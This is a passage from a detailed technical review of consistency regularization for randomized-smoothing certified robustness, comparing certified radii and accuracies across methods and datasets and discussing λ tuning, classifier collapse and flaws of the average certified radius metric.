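A copy's vote is correct if its gap is positive and wrong if it is negative. The two copies in the worked example have gaps of 2.20 and 0.41. The network trained with the penalty had lower gaps than the others, but its gaps varied less. MACER's gaps spread over hundreds of units, which Jeong and Shin attribute to an objective that rewards a larger lead without limit. Stability training did not produce a distribution as narrow as the penalty's.

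A simple model shows why low but steady gaps can be better. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share of correct votes is Φ(μ/s), and the certified radius is

R = σμ/s

At a fixed σ, the radius depends only on the ratio of the gaps' mean to their standard deviation. At σ = 0.5, gaps with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 give a radius of 0.67. Gaps with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a radius of 2.0, even though the network is much less confident.

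A reviewer of Jeong and Shin's paper objected that an input can have a large output margin and still be close to a decision boundary if the network's output changes steeply there. This objection applies to the size of the margins in the histogram. However, the share of noisy copies with a negative margin does measure robustness in the input, because it determines p_A and therefore the certified radius. A histogram for a single image illustrates the idea but cannot show how the methods compare over a test set.

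### How new the method was

The split into natural and robust error comes from MACER, which is why one of the four reviewers of Jeong and Shin's paper listed "Somewhat limited novelty" as its weakness. The same reviewer called the method natural and elegant, and noted that it adds only two or three lines of code to MACER or Gaussian augmentation. According to the meta-review, all the reviewers supported acceptance and valued the method's simplicity and strong results.

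Jeong and Shin compare their method's role to that of TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalizes the difference between the predictions for a clean image and an attacked one. In both methods, a single weight controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. TRADES is closer in form to stability training, since both use the prediction for the clean image as the target.

### Other kinds of noise

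The penalty does not depend on the shape of the noise. If all copies agree, the winning class gets every vote, which is the best case for any certificate that improves with the vote share. Jeong and Shin therefore suggest, but did not test, using the penalty with other noise, such as Laplace noise for guarantees in ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates).

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, tested a related penalty with two kinds of noise. They cite earlier work that found uniform noise, rather than Laplace noise, to be the best choice for ℓ1 guarantees. Their networks train on the sum of a Gaussian draw and a uniform draw, and the loss is

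−log F_y(x + ε_GU) + β · [ KL(F(x + ε_GU) ‖ F(x + ε_G)) + KL(F(x + ε_GU) ‖ F(x + ε_U)) ]

where the subscripts mark Gaussian noise, uniform noise and their sum. The prediction under the combined noise gets the label and serves as the target for the other two. The penalty prepares the network for certification, which uses Gaussian and uniform noise separately. It has no entropy term and no mean prediction.

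On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the ACR at a certification noise of 0.60 from 0.570 to 0.742 when training used Gaussian noise of 0.50 and uniform noise of standard deviation 0.433. Clean accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.3%. With twice the training noise and a certification noise of 1.00, the ACR rose from 0.592 to 0.769. These gains suggest that the benefit of agreement among noisy copies does not depend on using the mean as the target. All of these certificates use Gaussian noise, so they provide little evidence about the penalty's effect on ℓ1 guarantees from uniform noise. Certifying the first network with both kinds of noise and combining the results raised its average ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783, but that gain comes from the certification procedure.

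Nandi and colleagues also certified networks at noise levels other than the training level, which provides some of the direct evidence on matched noise that earlier work lacked. A network trained with Gaussian augmentation at 1.00 had a higher ACR when certified at 0.80 (0.531) than at 1.00 (0.492), and slightly higher clean accuracy. When a network trained at 0.25 with Jeong and Shin's penalty was certified at 0.30 instead of 0.25, its ACR rose from 0.545 to 0.584, while its clean accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.8%. Part of the ACR gain comes from the sampling ceiling, which rises from 0.95 to 1.14. A network whose votes are already nearly unanimous at 0.25 benefits from the higher ceiling if its votes remain steady under the extra noise.

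## Gains from consistency regularization at each noise level

On CIFAR-10, the consistency penalty raised the ACR by 30% to 40% at all three noise levels that Jeong and Shin tested. Most of the increase came from large radii. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the noise level and λ. On ImageNet, the ACR rose by 10% to 15%.

### CIFAR-10

Jeong and Shin trained ResNet-110 for 150 epochs with two noisy copies of each image per step (m = 2) and certified every network at its training noise level. They used networks released by earlier authors for the Gaussian augmentation baseline where they could. The scores below come from the earlier version of their paper, in which λ also weights the entropy of the mean prediction. Accuracies are in percent.

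| σ | λ | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no penalty | 0.424 | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.551 | 75.9 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | no penalty | 0.525 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.725 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 0 |
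| 0.50 | 20 | 0.737 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 43.4 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | no penalty | 0.542 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0.727 | 47.1 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 33.5 | 29.2 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0.742 | 43.8 | 40.1 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.4 | 21.7 | 16.3 |

The changes from the baseline, in percentage points, are as follows.

| σ | λ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.0 |
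|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +15.4 | +21.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | 10 | −0.9 | +3.3 | +8.1 | +11.3 | +14.4 | +15.3 | +14.5 | +12.2 | – |
| 0.50 | 20 | −6.7 | −1.0 | +5.9 | +10.9 | +15.8 | +18.6 | +18.7 | +17.1 | – |
| 1.00 | 10 | −0.1 | +3.5 | +4.1 | +5.7 | +7.6 | +7.9 | +7.9 | +6.6 | +5.6 |
| 1.00 | 20 | −3.4 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +4.5 | +6.8 | +7.6 | +7.7 | +7.1 | +6.3 |

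At the two higher noise levels, the gain in percentage points eventually stops growing as the radius increases, because few images are certified at the largest radii under either method. The relative gain keeps growing. At σ = 0.50 and a radius of 1.75, a penalty with λ = 20 raises certified accuracy from 3.9% to 21.0%.

The gains at σ = 0.25 and 0.50 are similar when the radius is measured in units of σ. This is equivalent to comparing vote shares, since a radius of σ requires 84.1% of the votes, 2σ requires 97.7% and 3σ requires 99.87%. With λ = 20, certified accuracy at these three radii rises by 6.3, 15.4 and 21.8 points at σ = 0.25, and by 5.9, 15.8 and 18.7 points at σ = 0.50. The penalty therefore helps most on images whose votes were already nearly unanimous, as expected from a loss that gives extra weight to the last few wrong votes.

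Raising λ from 10 to 20 at σ = 0.50 increases the ACR by only 0.012 and lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Certified accuracy is also lower at every radius up to 0.75, so the larger weight makes sense only if radii of 1.0 and above matter most.

The penalty also changes the choice of noise level. Under Gaussian augmentation, more noise pays off well before the lower noise level reaches its ceiling. At a radius of 0.75, for example, the network trained at 0.50 certifies 32.5% of the images and the one trained at 0.25 only 25.1%. With λ = 20 the order is reversed, 43.4% against 46.9%, and the network with less noise is ahead at every reported radius that it can certify. The same holds between 0.50 and 1.00. One can then choose the lowest noise level whose ceiling lies comfortably above the radius one needs. (With λ = 10 at both levels, the network trained at 1.00 still overtakes the one trained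 at 0.50 at a radius of 1.75.)

### A doubtful baseline at σ = 1.00

All ten accuracies that Jeong and Shin report for the baseline at σ = 1.00 are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be in a test on 500 images. On the full test set of 10,000, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The rows for the penalty do not have this pattern, so the baseline accuracies probably come from a much smaller sample.

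A later measurement supports this suspicion. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) report a baseline ACR of 0.511 instead of 0.542 in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. Their baseline has almost the same clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 is only 6.6% instead of 10.0%. The standard error of an ACR from 500 images at this noise level is about 0.03, so sampling could explain the whole difference in ACR. Against the lower baseline, the gain at σ = 1.00 is 42% with λ = 10 and 45% with λ = 20, which makes the relative gain rise steadily with the noise level.

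For the published penalty, which fixes the entropy weight at 0.5, the same paper reports an ACR of 0.552 at σ = 0.25, 0.720 at σ = 0.50 and 0.756 at σ = 1.00, with clean accuracies of 75.8%, 64.3% and 46.3%. The two forms of the penalty therefore perform about equally well on CIFAR-10, and the published one keeps clean accuracy within 1.4 points of the baseline at all three noise levels.

### SmoothAdv, MACER and training time

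The usual baselines are two older methods, SmoothAdv and MACER. SmoothAdv searches for adversarial images at every training step and trains on noisy copies of them. MACER adds an estimate of the certified radius to the loss.

The table gives the ACR on CIFAR-10 with clean accuracy in brackets, using the setting with the highest ACR for each method. The training times are for σ = 0.50 on one NVIDIA TITAN X (Pascal) card.

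| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.424 (76.6) | 0.525 (65.7) | 0.542 (47.2) | 4.6 |
| With consistency penalty | 0.551 (75.9) | 0.737 (59.0) | 0.742 (43.8) | 8.7 |
| MACER | 0.531 (79.5) | 0.691 (64.2) | 0.744 (41.4) | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 (73.4) | 0.717 (53.1) | 0.785 (45.6) | 23.1 |

The penalty has the highest ACR at the two lower noise levels, but SmoothAdv is clearly ahead at σ = 1.00. At σ = 0.25, MACER is better than the penalty at small radii. It certifies 69.0% of images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 67.5% for the penalty, but it is 6.3 points behind at a radius of 0.75.

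SmoothAdv had the advantage of more tuning in this comparison. Its developers had searched over hundreds of trained models, and Jeong and Shin used the best one for each noise level. For consistency regularization, Jeong and Shin chose the penalty's λ from a few values.

The penalty's main advantage is that it trains faster than SmoothAdv and MACER. It nearly doubles the training time of Gaussian augmentation because the network processes two copies of each image, whereas SmoothAdv multiplies that time by five and MACER by three. MACER also uses 9.4 GB of graphics memory at its peak, compared with about 3 GB for the others. The training times are only roughly comparable because Jeong and Shin ran every baseline with its own released code.

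The 2022 comparison includes two newer methods, SmoothMix and CAT-RS. SmoothMix, which trains on mixtures of images and adversarially altered versions of them, reached ACRs of 0.553, 0.737 and 0.773 at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, so it only ties with the penalty at σ = 0.50 and stays below SmoothAdv at σ = 1.00. CAT-RS, which Jeong and colleagues propose in the same paper, reached 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815, beating the penalty, MACER and SmoothAdv at every noise level. It uses four noisy copies of each image to estimate how reliably the network classifies it. When the network misclassifies some of the copies, CAT-RS trains mostly on the easier ones. Otherwise, it searches for noise that makes the prediction disagree most with a fixed target, which resembles an adversarial version of the consistency penalty. Both methods are slow to train, however. CAT-RS takes 25.3 hours, and SmoothMix takes 12.5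 or 33.3, depending on the number of copies. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS improves ACR by 0.010 over the simple penalty but takes nearly three times as long to train.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Jeong and Shin trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with λ = 10 and certified 500 images.

| σ | Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 | Radius 3.5 |
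|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.733 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | With penalty | 0.809 | 54 | 48 | 41 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 0.825 | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.875 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 1.00 | With penalty | 1.008 | 41 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
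| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 1.040 | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The pattern is the same as on CIFAR-10, but weaker. Clean accuracy falls by 3 points at both noise levels. At σ = 0.50, certified accuracy rises by 2, 4 and 8 points at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. At σ = 1.00, the penalty lowers certified accuracy by a point at radius 0.5, raises it by a point at 1.0, and raises it by 4 to 7 points at larger radii. SmoothAdv has a slightly higher ACR at both noise levels.

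With only 500 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the differences of 1 to 4 points are weak evidence individually. ACR rises by 0.076 at σ = 0.50 and 0.133 at σ = 1.00. These gains would have standard errors of roughly 0.05 and 0.08 if the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, but the actual errors are smaller because both were tested on the same images. The gain is probably real, especially since it appears at both noise levels and at the same end of the curve as on CIFAR-10, but its size is uncertain.

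Jeong and colleagues report that the published penalty at σ = 1.00 gives an ACR of 0.982, a gain of 12%. In their table, the penalty does not beat the baseline until a radius of 1.5.

### Why the gain differs between datasets

On MNIST the penalty helps much less. With λ = 20, it raised the mean ACR over five training runs from 0.911 to 0.930 (2%) at σ = 0.25, from 1.558 to 1.665 (7%) at σ = 0.50, and from 1.618 to 1.749 (8%) at σ = 1.00. The standard deviations were at most 0.003. Clean accuracy hardly changed at the two lower noise levels but fell from 96.4% to 92.5% at σ = 1.00.

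One reason is the ceiling of 3.81σ on the certified radius. The mean radius of the correctly classified images equals the ACR divided by clean accuracy. For MNIST at σ = 0.25, this is already 96% of the ceiling under Gaussian augmentation, so no training method could add much. The next table gives the same calculation at σ = 0.50 for five datasets. The ImageNet figures come from Jeong and Shin, and the rest from Jeong and colleagues, who added Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes).

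| Dataset | Mean radius as share of ceiling, no penalty | ACR, no penalty | ACR, penalty | ACR, SmoothAdv | Change in clean accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82% | 1.557 | 1.655 (+6%) | 1.687 (+8%) | 0 |
| ImageNet | 67% | 0.733 | 0.809 (+10%) | 0.825 (+13%) | −3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64% | 1.056 | 1.212 (+15%) | 1.255 (+19%) | −1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 0.525 | 0.720 (+37%) | 0.684 (+30%) | −1.4 |
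| CIFAR-100 | 37% | 0.259 | 0.275 (+6%) | 0.342 (+32%) | −12.2 |

On the first four datasets, the penalty helps more where the baseline is further below the ceiling. SmoothAdv's gains follow the same order, which suggests that the differences come mainly from the datasets rather than the penalty. ImageNet networks are closer to the ceiling than CIFAR-10 networks because ImageNet photographs are larger and stay recognisable under noise that obscures a 32 × 32 image. When an ImageNet network classifies a photograph correctly, the correct class usually wins the vote over noisy copies by a wide margin.

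Something besides the ceiling also limits the mean radius. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, the mean radius is 44% of the ceiling, yet the penalty raises it by only 8% and SmoothAdv by only 10%. Jeong and Shin don't explain why, but digits of different classes may lie too close together for radii much above 2.

On CIFAR-100, the ACR has plenty of room to improve, and SmoothAdv does improve it, but the consistency penalty raises it by only 6% and lowers clean accuracy from 36.5% to 24.3%. At σ = 0.25, the penalty raises the ACR by 15%, from 0.228 to 0.263, but lowers clean accuracy from 48.9% to 39.3%. Jeong and colleagues used the same λ as on CIFAR-10, which was probably too large. With 100 classes, the true label starts with a much lower probability, so a strong penalty for disagreement can make it harder for the classifier to learn the labels. Carrying λ over to a task with many more classes is risky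 without checking clean accuracy.

### Other networks, corrupted images and SmoothAdv with the penalty

Consistency regularization also improves networks other than ResNet-110. At σ = 0.50 and λ = 20, Jeong and Shin raised the ACR from 0.524 to 0.699 (33%) on ResNet-20 and from 0.494 to 0.679 (37%) on DenseNet-40. Clean accuracy fell by 10.3 and 10.8 points on these smaller networks, compared with 6.7 on ResNet-110. SmoothAdv reached ACRs of 0.692 and 0.671 with a standard setting and did worse with the settings tuned for ResNet-110. Thus λ = 20 transferred to other networks on the same data better than SmoothAdv's settings did.

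The gain persists on corrupted images. Jeong and colleagues trained networks at σ = 0.25 and certified them on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression. The penalty raised the average ACR over all corruptions from 0.343 to 0.444, a 29% gain, almost the same as on intact images. Accuracy at radius 0 rose by 1.2 points instead of falling.

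Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv yields little improvement. Jeong and Shin report the following ACRs on CIFAR-10, again using the best SmoothAdv setting for each noise level.

| σ | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with penalty | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.544 | 0.555 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 2 |

These are single runs, and differences of about 0.01 could be due to chance. On MNIST, where five runs are available, the penalty had no effect on SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25, added 0.003 at σ = 0.50 and added 0.030 at σ = 1.00. Only the gain at σ = 1.00 is large compared with the variation between runs. SmoothAdv and the penalty seem to remove mostly the same errors.

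### Whether the penalty causes the gain

One weakness of the main CIFAR-10 scores is that each score comes from a single training run. Another is that the baselines may have had a different training schedule from the networks with the penalty. This difference could matter because Carmon and colleagues had shown that new training settings alone could add 2 to 3 points to Gaussian augmentation at most radii.

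Jeong and colleagues trained five networks per method at σ = 0.50 and certified each on 2,000 test images. The ACR was 0.541 for Gaussian augmentation, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and 0.717 for the published penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This difference of 0.176 is far too large to come from random variation between training runs, which resolves the first concern. The penalty's lead of 0.016 over SmoothAdv (0.701, with a standard deviation of 0.015) is much less certain.

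These runs also make it unlikely that the schedule explains the gain. Only one network was released, so Jeong and colleagues must have trained most of the five baselines with different random seeds themselves, and the gain was still 33%. The ResNet-20 and DenseNet-40 baselines are further evidence against this explanation, since Cohen and colleagues used only ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

Training with m = 2 and λ = 0 would show whether the second noisy copy helps without the penalty. The network would process as many noisy images as with the penalty, but the loss would not penalize disagreement between its predictions. Jeong and Shin list a result for λ = 0 on MNIST, but it is identical to their ordinary baseline, and they do not give the number of copies used.

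The closest experiment to this control on CIFAR-10 is an ablation of CAT-RS. Its baseline loss averages the cross-entropy over M noisy copies, with M = 4 by default. With ResNet-20 at σ = 0.50, the baseline reached an ACR of 0.523, almost the same as the 0.524 that Jeong and Shin report for ordinary Gaussian augmentation on the same architecture. If the baseline did train on four copies, the extra copies alone did not improve ACR. But the paper also lists the baseline's eight accuracies for CAT-RS with M = 1, next to an ACR of 0.661. The area under those accuracies is about 0.52, so at least one entry is wrong, and the baseline may have used only one copy.

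Jeong and Shin measured the same peak memory, 2.9 GB, with one copy per image and with two, which suggests that their code splits each batch into smaller parts when it uses two copies. If it updates the weights after each part, the network with the penalty also gets twice as many updates as the baseline.

Indirect evidence still suggests that the penalty is the main cause of the gains. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, raising m from 2 to 4 with the penalty in place increased the ACR by only 0.012, compared with 0.130 for introducing the penalty and second copy together. Extra copies alone should also improve accuracy at small radii or leave it unchanged, as they did when Mohapatra and colleagues used 10 or 25 copies without a penalty. The observed trade of clean accuracy for larger radii, which becomes steeper as λ increases, is expected from a penalty on disagreement. Training ResNet-110 once at each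 noise level with m = 2 and λ = 0 would settle the question and take about nine hours per network.

### Results from other groups

Jeong and Shin co-wrote the 2022 paper, so its measurements are not an independent replication. Nandi and colleagues, a separate group, measured an ACR of 0.545 with Jeong and Shin's penalty at σ = 0.25, close to the original 0.551.

Consistency regularization clearly failed in only one case, when training used differential privacy. Here differential privacy hides whether a particular image was in the training set, whereas PixelDP used it to certify predictions. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of training with randomized smoothing. For each training image, the procedure computes a gradient averaged over the clean image and its noisy copies. It then shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds noise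 to the sum of the gradients.

Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Gaussian augmentation greatly improved the certificates, but adding the consistency penalty made no significant difference at any noise level. They show these results only as curves. In non-private training, the penalty had raised the ACR on Fashion-MNIST by 11% to 15%, so the dataset does not explain the lack of improvement under private training.

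Other methods also gave little or no improvement over Gaussian augmentation in private training. On Fashion-MNIST at σ = 0.5, the ACR was 0.879 with Gaussian augmentation alone, 0.876 with stability training, 0.880 with MACER and 0.894 with SmoothAdv. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend plain Gaussian augmentation for private training from scratch.

Shortening the gradients is a plausible cause. Wu and colleagues note that it reduces the influence of hard images and increases that of easy ones. The consistency penalty similarly shifts training effort towards images that already have most of their votes right, so it may add little further benefit. The noise in the gradients could also prevent the network from correcting the last few wrong votes, which is how the penalty normally produces its gain. Wu and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they used settings from the original papers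 for the other regularizers without retuning them for private training.

Their experiments are also relevant to the missing control. Certified accuracy was largely the same whether training used one noisy copy of each image or the clean image plus two, four, six or eight noisy copies. This is consistent with extra copies contributing little by themselves, although results from small networks under private training may not carry over to ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

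## Setting the penalty's strength and recognising failure

Consistency regularization has two main settings, the penalty weight λ and the number of noisy copies m. Two copies are usually enough, so λ needs most of the tuning. The certified radius is smaller than it could be if λ is too low, while too high a value may make the network predict the same class for every image.

### A tuning procedure

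The published experiments support the following steps.

1. Choose σ so that the ceiling of 3.81σ lies comfortably above the required radius.
2. Set aside some training images for comparing settings, and keep the test set for the final measurement.
3. With m = 2, train one network at λ = 0 and others at λ = 5, 10 and 20. If clean accuracy drops sharply even at 5, add 1 and 2.
4. Certify the same images with every network, and plot certified accuracy against the radius.
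5. Pick the λ with the highest certified accuracy at the required radius, provided that its clean accuracy is acceptable. If it lies at the end of the range, extend the range.

Step 4 does not need the full 100,000 noisy copies per image. At the speed Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, certifying 500 images takes about two hours with 100,000 copies and 13 minutes with 10,000. Using 10,000 copies lowers the largest certifiable radius to 3.20σ.

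Published values of λ are a reasonable starting point. With the entropy weight fixed at 0.5, Jeong and colleagues used λ = 20 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 10 at the two higher noise levels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they used 10 and 5. They chose the values with the highest ACR in earlier published results, which were measured on test images, so their scores may be slightly too high.

### The λ sweep on MNIST

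Jeong and Shin trained networks on MNIST at σ = 1.00 with ten values of λ. They used the earlier form of their penalty, in which λ also weights the entropy of the mean prediction. Accuracies are in percent.

| λ | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.620 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1.707 | 96.0 | 81.0 | 63.1 | 38.7 | 15.5 |
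| 5 | 1.741 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 63.3 | 41.8 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 1.743 | 94.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 22.7 |
| 15 | 1.749 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 62.2 | 43.7 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 1.750 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 26.8 |
| 25 | 1.737 | 90.5 | 74.4 | 60.6 | 44.8 | 28.2 |
| 30 | 1.713 | 87.4 | 71.4 | 59.1 | 45.6 | 29.9 |
| 35 | 1.654 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 0.432 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

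The ACR peaks at λ = 20, but the peak is very flat. Setting λ = 1 gives two thirds of the gain and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Between λ = 5 and λ = 20, the ACR rises by 0.009 while clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points.

The best λ depends strongly on the radius. Training without the penalty is best up to a radius of 0.75, λ = 1 is best at 1.0, λ = 5 at 1.5, λ = 30 at 2.0 and λ = 35 at 2.5. At a radius of 2.5, the network trained with λ = 35 certifies almost three times as many images as the one trained without the penalty, but at 1.0 its certified accuracy is 13 percentage points lower. Choosing λ = 20 for its ACR would not give the best result at either radius.

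### More noisy copies

Jeong and Shin also trained MNIST networks with four and eight noisy copies of each image. The ACR barely changed.

| σ | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.930 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 0.50 | 1.665 | 1.672 | 1.670 |
| 1.00 | 1.750 | 1.762 | 1.771 |

At σ = 1.00, using eight noisy copies of each input instead of two raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 from 26.8% to 29.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Each training step also needs about four times as much compute.

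Part of the change may come from a stronger penalty, because the KL term has about half its full strength with two copies and seven eighths with eight. Reducing λ from 10 at m = 2 to about 5.7 at m = 8 would keep the penalty equally strong.

Extra copies also help training without the penalty, so the choice of baseline matters. Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation and four copies of each image. The table compares the resulting ACR, with clean accuracy in brackets, to the one-copy baseline and their measurements of networks trained with the penalty.

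| σ | No penalty, m = 1 | No penalty, m = 4 | Penalty, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 (76.6) | 0.486 (81.3) | 0.547 (75.8) |
| 0.50 | 0.525 (65.7) | 0.562 (68.7) | 0.716 (64.1) |
| 1.00 | 0.511 (47.1) | 0.534 (51.5) | 0.757 (45.7) |

Extra copies make more difference here than in the smaller experiments discussed earlier. Four copies without the penalty achieve half of the apparent gain over one-copy networks at σ = 0.25, a fifth at 0.50 and a tenth at 1.00. Other differences in training may contribute, since the one-copy networks came from other groups. The penalty still raises the ACR by 13%, 27% and 42% over the four-copy baseline, but it lowers clean accuracy by about five points here instead of one or two. Because extra copies can account for part of the gain, step 3 of the procedure trains the λ = 0 network with the same number of copies as the others.

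### The arithmetic of collapse

At λ = 40, the MNIST network has the same accuracy of 11.3% at every radius. A constant classifier, which returns one class whatever the input, would produce exactly this pattern. All its noisy copies vote the same way, so each image that belongs to the chosen class gets the largest possible radius, 3.81σ. Every other image is misclassified and counts as 0. Therefore

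ACR = (share of test images in the chosen class) × 3.81σ

With a share of 11.3% and σ = 1.00, this gives 0.43, which matches the reported 0.432. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network probably labels every image as a 1.

The same check works for the stability-trained networks that collapsed on CIFAR-10 at λ = 5 and above.

| σ | Accuracy | Ceiling | Accuracy × ceiling | Reported ACR |
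|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.7% | 0.95 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 10.8% | 1.91 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 1.00 | 10.0% | 3.81 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

Each class makes up exactly 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a constant classifier would score 10.0% on the full test set. The networks at the two lower noise levels may have assigned a few images to a different class, with unanimous votes.

Another check is the mean radius of the correctly classified images as a share of the ceiling. In the MNIST sweep this ratio is 44% without the penalty, 50% at λ = 20, 53% at λ = 35 and 100% at λ = 40. The ratio also rises when collapse is only partial. With stability training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, it doubles from 32% at λ = 1 to 64% at λ = 2, while clean accuracy falls from 43.5% to 17.0%. A high ratio is harmless if accuracy is also high, as on MNIST at σ = 0.25.

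A full collapse is hard to predict from the ratio, but clean accuracy gives some warning. As λ increases from 20 in steps of 5, clean accuracy falls by 2.0, 3.1 and 5.8 points, then by 70 at the next step. Once the drops start to grow, increasing λ further is risky.

A heavily weighted entropy term probably leads to this outcome because the network can remove most of the loss without learning anything about the images. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the network ignores the image. If it gives every class a probability of 10%, as an untrained network roughly does, the label loss and the entropy are both ln 10, or 2.30. With an entropy weight of 40, the total loss is 94.4. If the network instead gives one class a probability of 99.7% on every image, the label loss rises to about 7.3, but the weighted entropy falls to about 1.0. The total is then 8.3, a reduction of more than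 90%.

With an entropy weight of 0.5, the uniform prediction has a total loss of only 3.5, so becoming confident in a single class would raise it. This simplified case does not predict the exact λ at which training fails.

### Other signs of failure

Jeong and Shin found that squared-error and KL penalties without an entropy term can fail in the opposite way, by making predictions nearly uniform. The average entropy of the mean prediction then approaches ln K for K classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

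Accuracy may still be high at this stage, because the vote depends only on which class is ahead, even if the lead is slight. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, raising λ from 20 to 100 under squared error lowered clean accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.5%. But the ACR fell from 1.677 to 1.570, below the 1.620 of training without a penalty, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 fell from 18.4% to 14.3%. If raising λ lowers accuracy at both small and large radii, λ is too high for any purpose. The KL penalty was less sensitive to λ, with an ACR of 1.713 at λ = 20 and 1.683 at λ = 100.

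Counting how often the smoothed classifier predicts each class also helps, because overall accuracy can hide the loss of a single class, as in the network that Mohapatra and colleagues trained with 50 noisy copies at σ = 0.50.

### What the average certified radius rewards

In the MNIST sweep, the network trained with λ = 35 misclassifies 18.4% of the test images, five times as many as the network trained without the penalty. Its ACR is still higher, 1.654 against 1.620, because larger radii on easy images outweigh the extra errors.

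Sun and colleagues consider this bias serious enough to abandon ACR. They reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten used a customised network and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone and did not achieve higher certified accuracy at every radius.

Their theorem states that a constant classifier can reach any ACR with enough noisy copies. This is because the maximum radius grows without limit as the number of copies increases, and the most common of K classes contains at least 1/K of the images. But with many classes, the growth is far too slow to matter. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.19 with the usual 100,000 copies. Matching the penalty's ACR of 0.72 would take about 10⁴⁷ copies.

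With two classes, a constant classifier can have a higher ACR than a much more accurate one. In an example from the same paper, the classes are equally common and σ is 1. One classifier is constant, so it misclassifies half of the images. The other gets 90% of the votes right on every image, so it misclassifies none. With 50 copies, the constant classifier has the higher ACR (0.565 against 0.544). With 100 copies it has the lower ACR (0.750 against 0.756), but with 200 it is ahead again (0.913 against 0.909), and it stays ahead with more copies.

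The more practical objection concerns hard images, for which less than half of the votes are correct. These images add nothing to the ACR, so raising the share of correct votes for one of them from 10% to 45% leaves the ACR unchanged. To test whether training methods neglect hard images, Sun and colleagues measured the average size of the gradient from images above and below one half of the votes, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50. The gradient from easy images was 0.45 times as large as that from hard ones under Gaussian augmentation, and 0.78 times as large with the consistency penalty. This supports the view that the penalty shifts training effort towards images that already have most of their votes right.

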